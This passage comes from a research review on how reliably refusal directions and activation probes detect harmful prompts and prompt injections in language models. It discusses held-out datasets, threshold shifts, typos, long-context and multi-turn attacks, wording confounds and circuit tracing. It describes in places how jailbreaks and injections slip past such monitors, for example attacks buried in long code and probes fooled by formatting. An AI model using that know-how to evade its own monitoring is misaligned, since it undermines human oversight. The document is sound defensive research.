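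The drop in accuracy on a single dataset can be far from the average. Llama's accuracy on one collection of prompt injections fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that collection was left out of training, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The results also varied between models. On a set of malicious instructions inside the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

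The same experiments compared probes on raw activations with probes on sparse-autoencoder features. On Llama, the autoencoder probes carried over worse to new datasets, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.912 for raw activations, although one might expect features that stand for recognisable concepts to carry over better. This agrees with what Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported in 2025. On Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder probe did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3% for the raw probe. The Gemma figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so part of the difference may come from where the scores fell relative to that threshold rather than from how well the probes told the prompts apart.

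Leaving a whole attack family out of training is an even harder test for some families. Llama's probe detected 71.1% of plain harmful requests when training left out one of the two datasets of such requests, and 44.6% when it left out both. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, removing the whole family lowered detection by only about one percentage point more than removing a single dataset. A probe that detects a new dataset of harmful requests may therefore depend on having trained on a similar one, and leaving out one dataset at a time cannot reveal this.

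### Lost ranking and shifted thresholds

When a probe does badly on a new dataset, it may no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may still score harmful prompts higher, but the scores have shifted so that the old threshold no longer falls between the two groups. AUROC separates these cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half.

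Here is an invented example with two classifiers, each tested on five harmful and five harmless prompts from a new source. Both flag a prompt when its score exceeds 0.5.

| | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 0 of 5 | 0.96 |
| Classifier B | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 | 2 of 5 | 0.48 |

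Classifier A scores the harmful prompt higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, so its AUROC is 24/25 = 0.96. In the remaining pair, the harmful prompt scores 0.20 and the harmless one 0.25. Classifier A's accuracy on a test set with only harmful prompts would be 0%, but lowering the threshold to 0.28 would catch four of the five harmful prompts with no false alarms. Classifier B has 40% accuracy on the harmful-only set, but it ranks only 12 of the 25 pairs correctly, and no threshold will make it useful.

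A dataset with only harmful prompts has no AUROC, because there are no harmless prompts to compare them with. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the leave-one-dataset-out procedure with 29 datasets, 22 of which contained only one class. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin) gets around this by comparing each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts, which yields an AUROC for nine datasets instead of four. But the malicious and harmless prompts often come from different sources, so a difference in format can raise the score.

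Differences in scale between probes may also explain some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama. Leave-one-dataset-out scores each dataset with a different probe, and combining the scores treats them as if they were on one scale. David and colleagues found that one type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 when they combined the scores. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking also got worse, with an AUROC of only 0.655 within the dataset of hidden instructions in emails, code and tables.

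Resetting a threshold requires labelled prompts from the new source, so someone who deploys Classifier A without them will catch no harmful prompts there. The claim that a finished detector works on a new source needs a fixed threshold, unlike the weaker claim that harmful prompts are distinguishable there.

AUROC can also overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If 100 of 100,000 messages are malicious, a detector that flags 1% of harmless messages raises 999 false alarms, so a monitor has to work at very low false-alarm rates. On one dataset in *Prompted to Discriminate*, a Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.954 but caught only 33.9% of the malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

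### Typing errors

Test prompts can differ from the training prompts in much smaller ways than coming from a different source. David and colleagues tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that read the last token of the user's message and had been trained on clean text. Without retraining it, they gave it prompts with an average of 3.3 altered characters, mostly near the end: a neighbouring key pressed by mistake, a missing full stop, a capital in the wrong place. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. This was after the threshold had been reset, so the drop came from worse ranking among the highest-scoring prompts, which has little effect on AUROC.

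The language model itself usually still interpreted the altered prompts correctly. When asked for the capital of "Crance", it took this to mean France and answered Paris. A second language model compared the first model's replies to clean and altered prompts, and judged that it had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. The pairs also included far more heavily corrupted prompts.

A typing error rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads a single position close to the error is therefore exposed to the full effect. When David and colleagues appended about 30 tokens of neutral text to the message and retrained the probe to read the end of that text, it caught 98.7% of malicious prompts with errors and 99.3% of those without. Probes that combine activations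 from the whole message lost half a point or less, but one that gave all tokens equal weight lost 16.8 points when every second word contained an error.

The researchers devised this mix of errors themselves and tested probes on only one model. The result still matters for refusal directions, which researchers also commonly read at one or a few positions near the end of a prompt. The loss from typing errors is small compared with the loss on prompts from a new source. On seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, the same kind of probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typing errors.

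### Long prompts, conversations and the wild

Kramár and colleagues trained their detectors on short prompts, but Gemini users can submit up to about a million tokens. Developers can foresee this difference in length but cannot easily train for it. To test the detectors on long inputs, Kramár and colleagues hid short attack requests in very long stretches of code. They also tested multi-turn conversations that begin innocently and become malicious, publicly known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed.

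| Attack prompts | Probe that averages over all tokens | Probe that looks for the worst short window | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Buried in long code | 99 | 3 | 6 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 63 | 26 | 14 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70 | 2 | 9 |
| Disguised as a story | 48 | 42 | 21 |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The second probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. This fixes the failure without any long prompts in training, but taking a maximum can produce false positives. A related probe that kept the highest score over individual tokens caught all the buried attacks but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

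The other rows are less encouraging. The windowed probe missed a quarter of the attacks in the multi-turn test conversations, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. It was hardly better than the averaging probe on disguised attacks. The two probes differ by only five points on short attacks, so a test limited to those would have shown little sign of the 96-point gap on attacks buried in long code.

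In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin tested whether a probe works better when the user's message is followed by a short instruction to classify it, with the probe reading the activation at the end of the instruction. The phrase "in the wild" in the subtitle refers to testing on 13 benchmarks absent from training, not on messages from users of a deployed system. All the benchmarks were chat-style, and the tests included no multi-turn conversations. When the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", the average AUROC on left-out datasets rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. An instruction that used the meaningless classes "A" and "B" did about as well, although naming the real classes helped when few false alarms were allowed.

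The best wording of the added instruction depended on the type of probe, which would tempt a researcher to choose a wording for each probe after seeing the test scores. To avoid relying on such choices, David and Fomin also averaged over all the wordings they tried. On that average, probes that read many positions did better with an added instruction than without one in 22 of 24 combinations of model, layer and probe. They do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, citing a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that such probes can learn trigger words and patterns of instruction.

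### Can any set of test prompts be enough?

No benchmark can cover every way of phrasing a request, and new jailbreaks appear after testing ends, often because someone has studied the defence. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), as do Kramár and colleagues, for getting past twelve recent defences with attacks that adapted to them. On this view, leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn, or each of 29, shows only how well a probe handles the variety in existing prompts. Fomin largely accepts this, noting that the procedure tests a classifier against a fixed change of source rather than an opponent, and that it will understate the loss in deployment if the datasets share their methods.

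A claim can meet this objection by naming the prompts it covers. "This direction controls refusal" is open to the objection. The narrower claim that ablating the direction reduces refusal of direct harmful requests in English, on three benchmarks not used to find it, can remain true even if a new jailbreak appears. Other researchers can also see from it where to look for a failure, and a single left-out family of prompts on which the effect vanishes would refute the broader claim.

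This answer is good enough for a scientific claim about a mechanism. It is much less reassuring to a developer who wants to use the mechanism as a safeguard, because the developer does not choose the prompts. An attacker who reads the list of covered distributions will try prompts outside them. Held-out tests can expose a weak safeguard with little effort, but confidence in a strong one also requires people trying to break it.

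### What the single-direction claim passed

Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions on one set of prompts and reported results on another, so their claim passed the test on new items without the selection problem described above. It partly passed the test on a new dataset. The harmful test instructions came from JailbreakBench, which the team had not used to compute the direction, but that benchmark includes some requests from older collections that the team did use. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca in both discovery and testing.

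The main experiments used direct requests, not real user traffic, so they did not test whether a direction found on one family of attacks also controls refusal on another. Repeating the experiment on 13 models showed that the result was not peculiar to one model, but it did not widen the range of prompts.

A side experiment in *Prompted to Discriminate* suggests that the missing tests could matter. David and Fomin computed a difference-of-averages direction, as Arditi and colleagues had, but left out one source of attacks each time and tested whether the direction separated that source from harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.96 on Qwen and 0.93 on Llama, but only 0.74 on Gemma. Gemma's directions for individual sources were almost unrelated, at about 80 degrees to one another on average. When the activations were read after the added instruction to classify the message, the directions nearly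 lined up and the AUROC rose to about 0.93, so the result depends heavily on where in the prompt one reads the activation.

These figures measure how well a direction predicts that a prompt is malicious. The experiment included no ablations or measurements of refusal. To test the 2024 claim in the same way, one would compute the direction with one attack family left out, ablate that direction, and check whether the model also stops refusing requests from that family.

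## Separating harmful meaning from wording, topic and format

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with everyday tasks from Alpaca that were not written to match them. A harmful prompt might ask how to build a pipe bomb, while a harmless one might ask for a poem about autumn. These prompts differ in topic, vocabulary, phrasing and probably length, as well as in harm. A direction computed from such sets, or a probe trained on them, could track any of these differences.

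Testing a probe on a new dataset can show that it relies on wording, topic or format only if those features are not associated with harmful meaning in the same way there. If the new harmful prompts are also full of violent words, a probe that responds to violent words will still score well.

### A two-by-two design

The remedy is to vary harm and wording independently. The word "hack" can appear in a harmful request ("How do I hack into my ex's email?") or a harmless one ("How do I hack together a bookshelf from old crates?"). Each request can also be written without "hack" ("How do I read my ex's email without her knowing?" and "How do I build a bookshelf from old crates?"). Suppose a model refuses these four kinds of prompts at the following invented rates.

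| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 90% |
| Harmless | 30% | 2% |

With wording held fixed, harm raises refusal by 96 − 30 = 66 points among alarming prompts and 90 − 2 = 88 points among plain ones, an average of 77. With harm held fixed, alarming wording raises refusal by 96 − 90 = 6 points for harmful requests and 30 − 2 = 28 points for harmless ones, an average of 17.

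The usual comparison sets harmful prompts with alarming wording against harmless prompts with plain wording. It gives 96 − 2 = 94 points, which is 77 + 17. The sum works for any four rates. If they are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, then

½[(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] + ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)] = *a* − *d*

A researcher who has only the two usual groups sees 94 and cannot divide it.

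The same identity holds for each entry of the average activations. If harm moves the average activation by (4, 0) and alarming wording moves it by (0, 3), the usual contrast gives (4, 3), the refusal direction in the first worked example. The direction alone doesn't show how much of it came from harm. A harmless prompt with alarming wording would score 1.8 higher along it than a plainly worded one, more than a third of the 5-point gap between the usual groups.

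Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, applied this design to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. Kwon fixed a list of alarming keywords in advance and used it to sort existing harmful and harmless prompts into four groups of 120. The model refused all the harmful prompts, with or without keywords, as well as 59% of the harmless prompts with keywords and 8% of those without. By the arithmetic above, harm accounts for 66.5 percentage points and wording for 25.5.

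The figure for wording is unreliable. The alarming harmless prompts all came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the plain ones all came from Alpaca, so the 51-point gap between them includes any other differences between the two sources. Kwon calls it an upper bound. Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, which avoids that problem, but if a model refuses everything in both groups, the comparison can't detect an effect of wording. SmolLM2, which refuses less often, refused 66% of the harmful prompts with keywords and 59% of those without. If those groups also held 120 prompts each, a gap of 7 points could easily be chance. The two groups also contained different requests, not rewrites of the same ones, so topic may still vary between them. Harm still seems to matter more than wording in these two small models, since harmful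 requests without keywords drew far more refusals than harmless ones with them.

### What probes learn from ordinary datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for harmful prompts detect harm at all. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, accuracy was above 98%.

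They then trained the probe on Alpaca plus one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on datasets it had not seen. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and to between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, accuracy stayed between 79.2% and 95.2%.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so the probe's accuracy on them is the percentage it flags at a fixed threshold. A low percentage could reflect shifted scores, as with Classifier A in the previous section. Dolly helps check for this because the probe's errors on it are false alarms at the same threshold. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged for two of the models.

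| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. This made it useless as a detector at its set threshold, but it may still have ranked the prompts fairly well. With 16.5% of HarmBench and 20.8% of Dolly flagged, the AUROC between the two could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83. These results therefore show that the detectors do not carry over to new datasets. Wang and colleagues also conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harm, but that has to rest on their other experiments.

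One of these replaced the probe with naive Bayes, a classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases (n-grams), not a language model. Its accuracy on prompts from the training datasets ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. The datasets are therefore separable by vocabulary. A probe's 98% accuracy on them is no evidence that it uses anything deeper, or that it uses vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. More tellingly, probes on the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, already reached 94% to 98%.

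In the most informative experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on the original harmful prompts and a harmless dataset should classify these rewritten prompts as harmless, but it did so for only 8% to 37% of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, changing their phrasing but not their harmless content, and the probe classified 82.7% to 100% of them as harmless.

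This is good evidence that phrasing can be enough to set off such a probe, but weaker evidence that harm plays no part. The experiment covers three of the four groups in the two-by-two design, namely harmful requests in the typical phrasing and harmless requests in both that phrasing and another. The published results don't include the fourth group, harmful requests paraphrased in the same way. If the probe still caught those, it would be responding to both harm and phrasing. The copies may also be odd text, because the instructions to GPT-4o called for words that sound like the ones they replace and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money".

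Alarming words can also trigger the probes, which flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Kwon's probe, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, flagged only 12% of them, but it also gave XSTest's harmful questions an average score of just 0.49 out of 1. When Kwon added more sources of harmful prompts to the training data, the share of harmless questions it flagged rose to 64%. How often such a probe mistakes alarming words for harm therefore appears to depend heavily on its training set.

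Wang and colleagues argue that the limitation lies in the probes, because three of the models classified prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench with 96.5% to 100% accuracy when asked directly whether each prompt was safe. But these are the same sort of unmatched datasets that made the probes look accurate. Asking the models about the harmless copies would have been a fairer test.

### Length, position and formatting

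The same problem arises with prompt injections, the planted instructions described in the previous section, and there the confounds can be simpler than vocabulary. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, probed a model that operates websites from screenshots and text. For attacks hidden in the page's text, they compared the probe with a classifier that received only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The classifier had an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe, which received 107,520 numbers, scored 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text attack. The classifier's perfect score is automatic because the difference in length is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack. Separating these attacks from their clean versions therefore cannot test whether a probe detects malicious content.

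For attacks displayed as a banner on the screenshot, text length did not separate attacked pages from clean ones, but the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.998. Li and colleagues then replaced the attack with gibberish in the same position, font and colour. The probe still separated these pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but it ranked attacks above gibberish with an AUROC of only 0.489, which is about chance. When the same banner held harmless instructions instead, the AUROC for ranking attacks above them was 0.718. The probe therefore mostly detected a banner with text in it, though it may have been somewhat sensitive to what the text said. The test set had only 20 cases of each kind, and the 95% interval for attacks versus gibberish was 0.327 to 0.647. Li and colleagues propose that a result like this supports the claim that a probe distinguishes clean pages from this type of attack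 on this dataset, but not the claim that it "detects malicious content".

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) extended this to six text-only models working as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The usual evaluation uses runs in which an attack occurs. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads the injected text, and the negative examples are the other moments in those runs. Positives and negatives therefore differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given seven numbers, four about position in the conversation and three about length, scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 with no access to the model.

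Kale and Vishwanath built better comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task with no injection. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tried harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then retrained the probe, including twins and look-alikes in its negative examples and attacks stripped of their formatting in its positive ones. The table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models, at the default threshold.

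| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Instruction to a human (harmless) | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack without formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Part of the improvement came from switching classifiers, but the new classifier still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the usual data. Adding each kind of negative to the training data mainly fixed its own shortcut. Adding only twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged, and adding only look-alikes left 37% of twins flagged. The problem is not limited to classifiers that use activations. A word-counting classifier given only the latest tool output flagged 81% of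 look-alikes after the usual training and 4% after training on the matched data.

The last row shows a drawback of matched training. In new applications, the retrained probe missed many more attacks that lacked formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's ordinary traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained one caught 74%. A probe that relies on shortcuts can detect attacks better wherever the shortcuts hold, but it's a poor basis for claims about how the model represents an injection. These results come from one benchmark, with twins and look-alikes built for a single attack format.

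### Matching prompts for refusal

Refusal directions need the same controls. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in matched groups of four to test whether a model declines a question it cannot answer in the same way as a request it should not fulfil. The prompts in each group share a topic and a template, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" One prompt names a fictional or unsupported target, which the model should decline for lack of knowledge. Another names a real but sensitive target, which it should decline for safety. Each of these two prompts has a control, a minimal edit that makes the question answerable or the request harmless.

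GPT-4o-mini generated the candidate pairs, and quality checks reduced them to 384. The team then added controls and checked those too, which left 269 groups of four prompts. They kept the 213 groups in which all six test models refused both prompts meant to be refused and answered both controls. The six models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each that the team had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

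Subtracting the controls from the refused prompts gives one direction for each type of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The paper also reports that each direction lies mostly along their shared midline, but this follows from the cosine, so it adds no evidence. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse control prompts more often. The effect was large in the retrained Llama and smaller in Gemma. The two types of refusal separated mainly in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

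A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason. The asymmetry fits that account, but it could also arise because the knowledge prompts contain a distinctive cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that a probe can use without learning anything about refusal.

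The safety probe's accuracy on safety prompts, which matters more here, was 82% to 86%, compared with more than 98% for the probes that Wang and colleagues tested on unmatched datasets. The comparison is rough because Son and colleagues had few prompts and measured accuracy at a layer chosen for another reason. Still, the task seems to get harder when topic and template no longer reveal the answer.

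### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Matching the wording of harmful and harmless prompts does not separate harm from refusal. In most datasets the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so comparing the two groups cannot distinguish a representation of harm from a representation of the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses.

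They read activations at two places in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. One was the last token of the user's instruction. The other was the last token of the template, the fixed markers that a chat system adds after every user message and before the model's reply. At each place they computed the average activation for refused harmful prompts and for accepted harmless ones, and scored every exceptional prompt by

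*s* = cos(activation, refused-harmful average) − cos(activation, accepted-harmless average)

A positive score means that the prompt lies closer to the group of refused harmful prompts. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model later accepted scored positive and harmless prompts that it later refused scored negative, so the scores followed harmfulness. At the end of the template, both signs reversed, so the scores followed refusal. A difference between datasets cannot easily explain this result, because the same prompts changed sign between the two positions.

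Zhao and colleagues computed a difference of averages at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the best refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Counting refusals alone might not have distinguished the two directions, so the team appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer was "No" for a harmless prompt, which resembles a refusal, and "Certainly" for a harmful one. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

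The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model classifies the request. The refusal direction's effect on that classification is less clear. If it pushes the model towards saying "No" whatever the question, it could hide a change in the model's judgement of harm. The test still shows that the two directions are distinct, because they have different effects.

Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2, but this is their weakest evidence that the two are separate. Kwon found a similarly low cosine on XSTest and at first took it as a sign that refusal relies on a separate feature. Kwon later withdrew that interpretation because the refused harmless prompts in XSTest are full of alarming words, so the "refusal" direction had partly picked up wording. Zhao and colleagues also took their refused harmless prompts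 from XSTest. Their conclusion is safer than the one Kwon withdrew because it also rests on the reversal between positions and the test with the appended question.

Earlier studies of refusal, including that of Arditi and colleagues, mostly measured activations at the end of the chat template. If Zhao and colleagues are right, contrasting harmful and harmless prompts at that position yields mainly a refusal direction, even though the prompts are labelled by harmfulness. This is consistent with the claim that the direction mediates refusal, but it is evidence against the direction being the model's representation of harm, a question Arditi and colleagues left open. It also means that when a jailbreak lowers activation along this direction, the model may still represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates often suppressed the refusal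 signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, although persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both.

### Objections to matched controls

Perfect matching is impossible because an edit that makes a harmful request harmless has to change some words, often the alarming ones. Son and colleagues' controls hold topic and template fixed but replace the sensitive target, so a direction computed from them may still include the effect of the target's name. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their gibberish banners, which kept the punctuation and mix of capitals of the real attacks. A matched control rules out only the confounds it holds fixed, and careful researchers list them. It helps to use several controls that are imperfect in different ways, as Kale and Vishwanath did with twins and look-alikes.

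Filtering prompts by the model's behaviour can remove the cases needed to distinguish harm from refusal. Son and colleagues discarded 56 of their 269 groups because at least one model refused a control or answered a prompt it was meant to refuse. This gives a clean contrast, but it excludes the cases where harm and refusal differ, on which Zhao and colleagues built their argument. In the remaining 213 groups, the labels "harmful" and "refused" coincide for every safety prompt, so no analysis of them could reveal separate directions for the two. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) similarly started with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and kept only those that a model refused, or complied with, in at least 80% of 25 attempts. A direction found this way describes the model when its behaviour is consistent, and borderline requests may work differently. Researchers could address this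 with little extra work by reporting the same measurements on the discarded prompts.

The most serious objection is that wording may be part of the mechanism. Safety training shows a model many harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model may come to refuse partly because of how those requests are phrased. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this by training models on 256 harmful requests and adding an explicit refusal only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a chosen keyword. The keyword became a cause of refusal, as the trained models complied less often with harmless requests that contained it and about as often as before with other harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides weaker, correlational evidence that wording contributes to refusal. Its "triggers" are harmful training prompts with the explicitly harmful words removed by GPT-4o.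 The harmless requests that models refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the harmless requests they answered did.

Whether wording is a confound therefore depends on the claim. A claim that a probe detects harmful intent needs evidence that it does so when the wording is held fixed. An explanation of why a model refuses should include the measured effect of wording, because a direction with that effect removed would not account for the 30% of harmless but alarming requests that the model in the invented example refuses. The 2024 claim is about refusal, so it could be true even if part of its direction comes from wording. It would need the two-by-two experiment on the direction itself, which means computing the harm part and the wording part separately, ablating each, and seeing which refusals disappear.

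## Intervening on the original model

Ablating the harm part and the wording part of a direction separately would directly change the model whose refusals need explaining. In much recent work, researchers instead build a second, more readable network that imitates the original, and trace the explanation there. Their findings describe the imitation, so to support a claim about the original, they have to change the corresponding part of the original and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

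The best-known example is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company, responded to prompts that included a harmful request and a jailbreak. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

### From a model to an attribution graph

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model arrived at one token of its reply to one prompt. It has five stages:

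1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the model's MLP updates from a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the updates at that layer and all later ones. The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and measure how far the transcoder's updates fall short. Add an error term for each gap. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from each earlier one, from the original run and hold them fixed.
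3. Work backwards from the chosen output token and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the features after it.
4. Discard the features that contributed little, then group and label the rest by hand.
5. Change the labelled features in the original model and compare the result with the graph's predictions.

Suppose a feature for harmful requests receives a total input of 5.0 on some prompt. A feature for a dangerous mixture of chemicals has an activation of 6 and a connection weight of 0.5, so it contributes 3.0. A feature for requests from a human user contributes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The remaining 0.8 comes from an error term, which has no interpretation. The graph predicts that switching off the chemicals feature will reduce the input to 2.0. If the harmful-request feature needs an input of 2.5 to become active, it should turn off, and refusal should become less likely.

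With the error terms in place, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms make up any difference. Without them, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original had predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence.)

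A better check is to make the same change in both networks and compare the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about individual steps, but they are less reliable for chains of steps through many layers, which explanations of refusal usually involve.

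A replacement can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. Friedman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on nested brackets, then simplified parts of them to make them easier to interpret. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on data like the training data but diverged on bracket structures absent from it. Jailbreaks are often unusual prompts, so a replacement could diverge from the original model on them too. The replacement's training data also matters. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on general text, without chat transcripts. A graph built from such a dictionary could omit refusal even if the original model had an elaborate mechanism for it.

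### A refusal traced and tested

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused, although it would advertise either product alone. Haiku usually starts refusals with "I", so the team traced the graph back from that token.

In the graph, features for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. These activated features for harmful requests, which activated features for refusal and then for saying "I". Features for warning the user were also present, but the refusal and assistant-role features suppressed them.

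The team then suppressed three groups of features in the original model, one group at a time:

| Features suppressed | What Haiku did |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the chemicals | Complied, though it added a warning later in the reply |
| Harmful request | Wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant roles | Issued a warning straight away instead of refusing |

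The second and third results are more convincing because damage to the model could easily stop it from refusing but would be unlikely to make it produce a fluent safety announcement. In the graph, the suppressed features had been inhibiting the warning features, which also explains why the warning appeared.

Ameisen and colleagues call these interventions ablations, but they multiplied the features' activations by −2 or −3. The features never have negative activations in normal operation, so no prompt would produce these values. Ameisen and colleagues link their choice of such strong interventions to the part of the model's computation that their features don't explain. If the features capture only some of the information about danger, setting them to zero leaves the rest in place. Making their activations negative compensates for the rest, but the result no longer shows what the model would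 do if it merely lacked those features.

The experiment covers one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also looked for connections between features that were consistent across prompts. Features for topics such as assassination and blackmail fed into the harmful-request feature. Graphs for 200 other harmful prompts showed several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests something more complicated than one yes-or-no classifier. These results describe the replacement model, so they are weaker evidence about Haiku than the three interventions.

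Some evidence from an open model also suggests that features for specific topics contribute to refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used three borderline prompts that Gemma-2-2B normally answers. For one, about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, it found a sparse-autoencoder feature for infectious disease that could trigger a refusal. Because the prompts were deliberately borderline, the model may be much easier to push into refusing them than into refusing an ordinary harmless request.

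### A jailbreak and the limits of the graph

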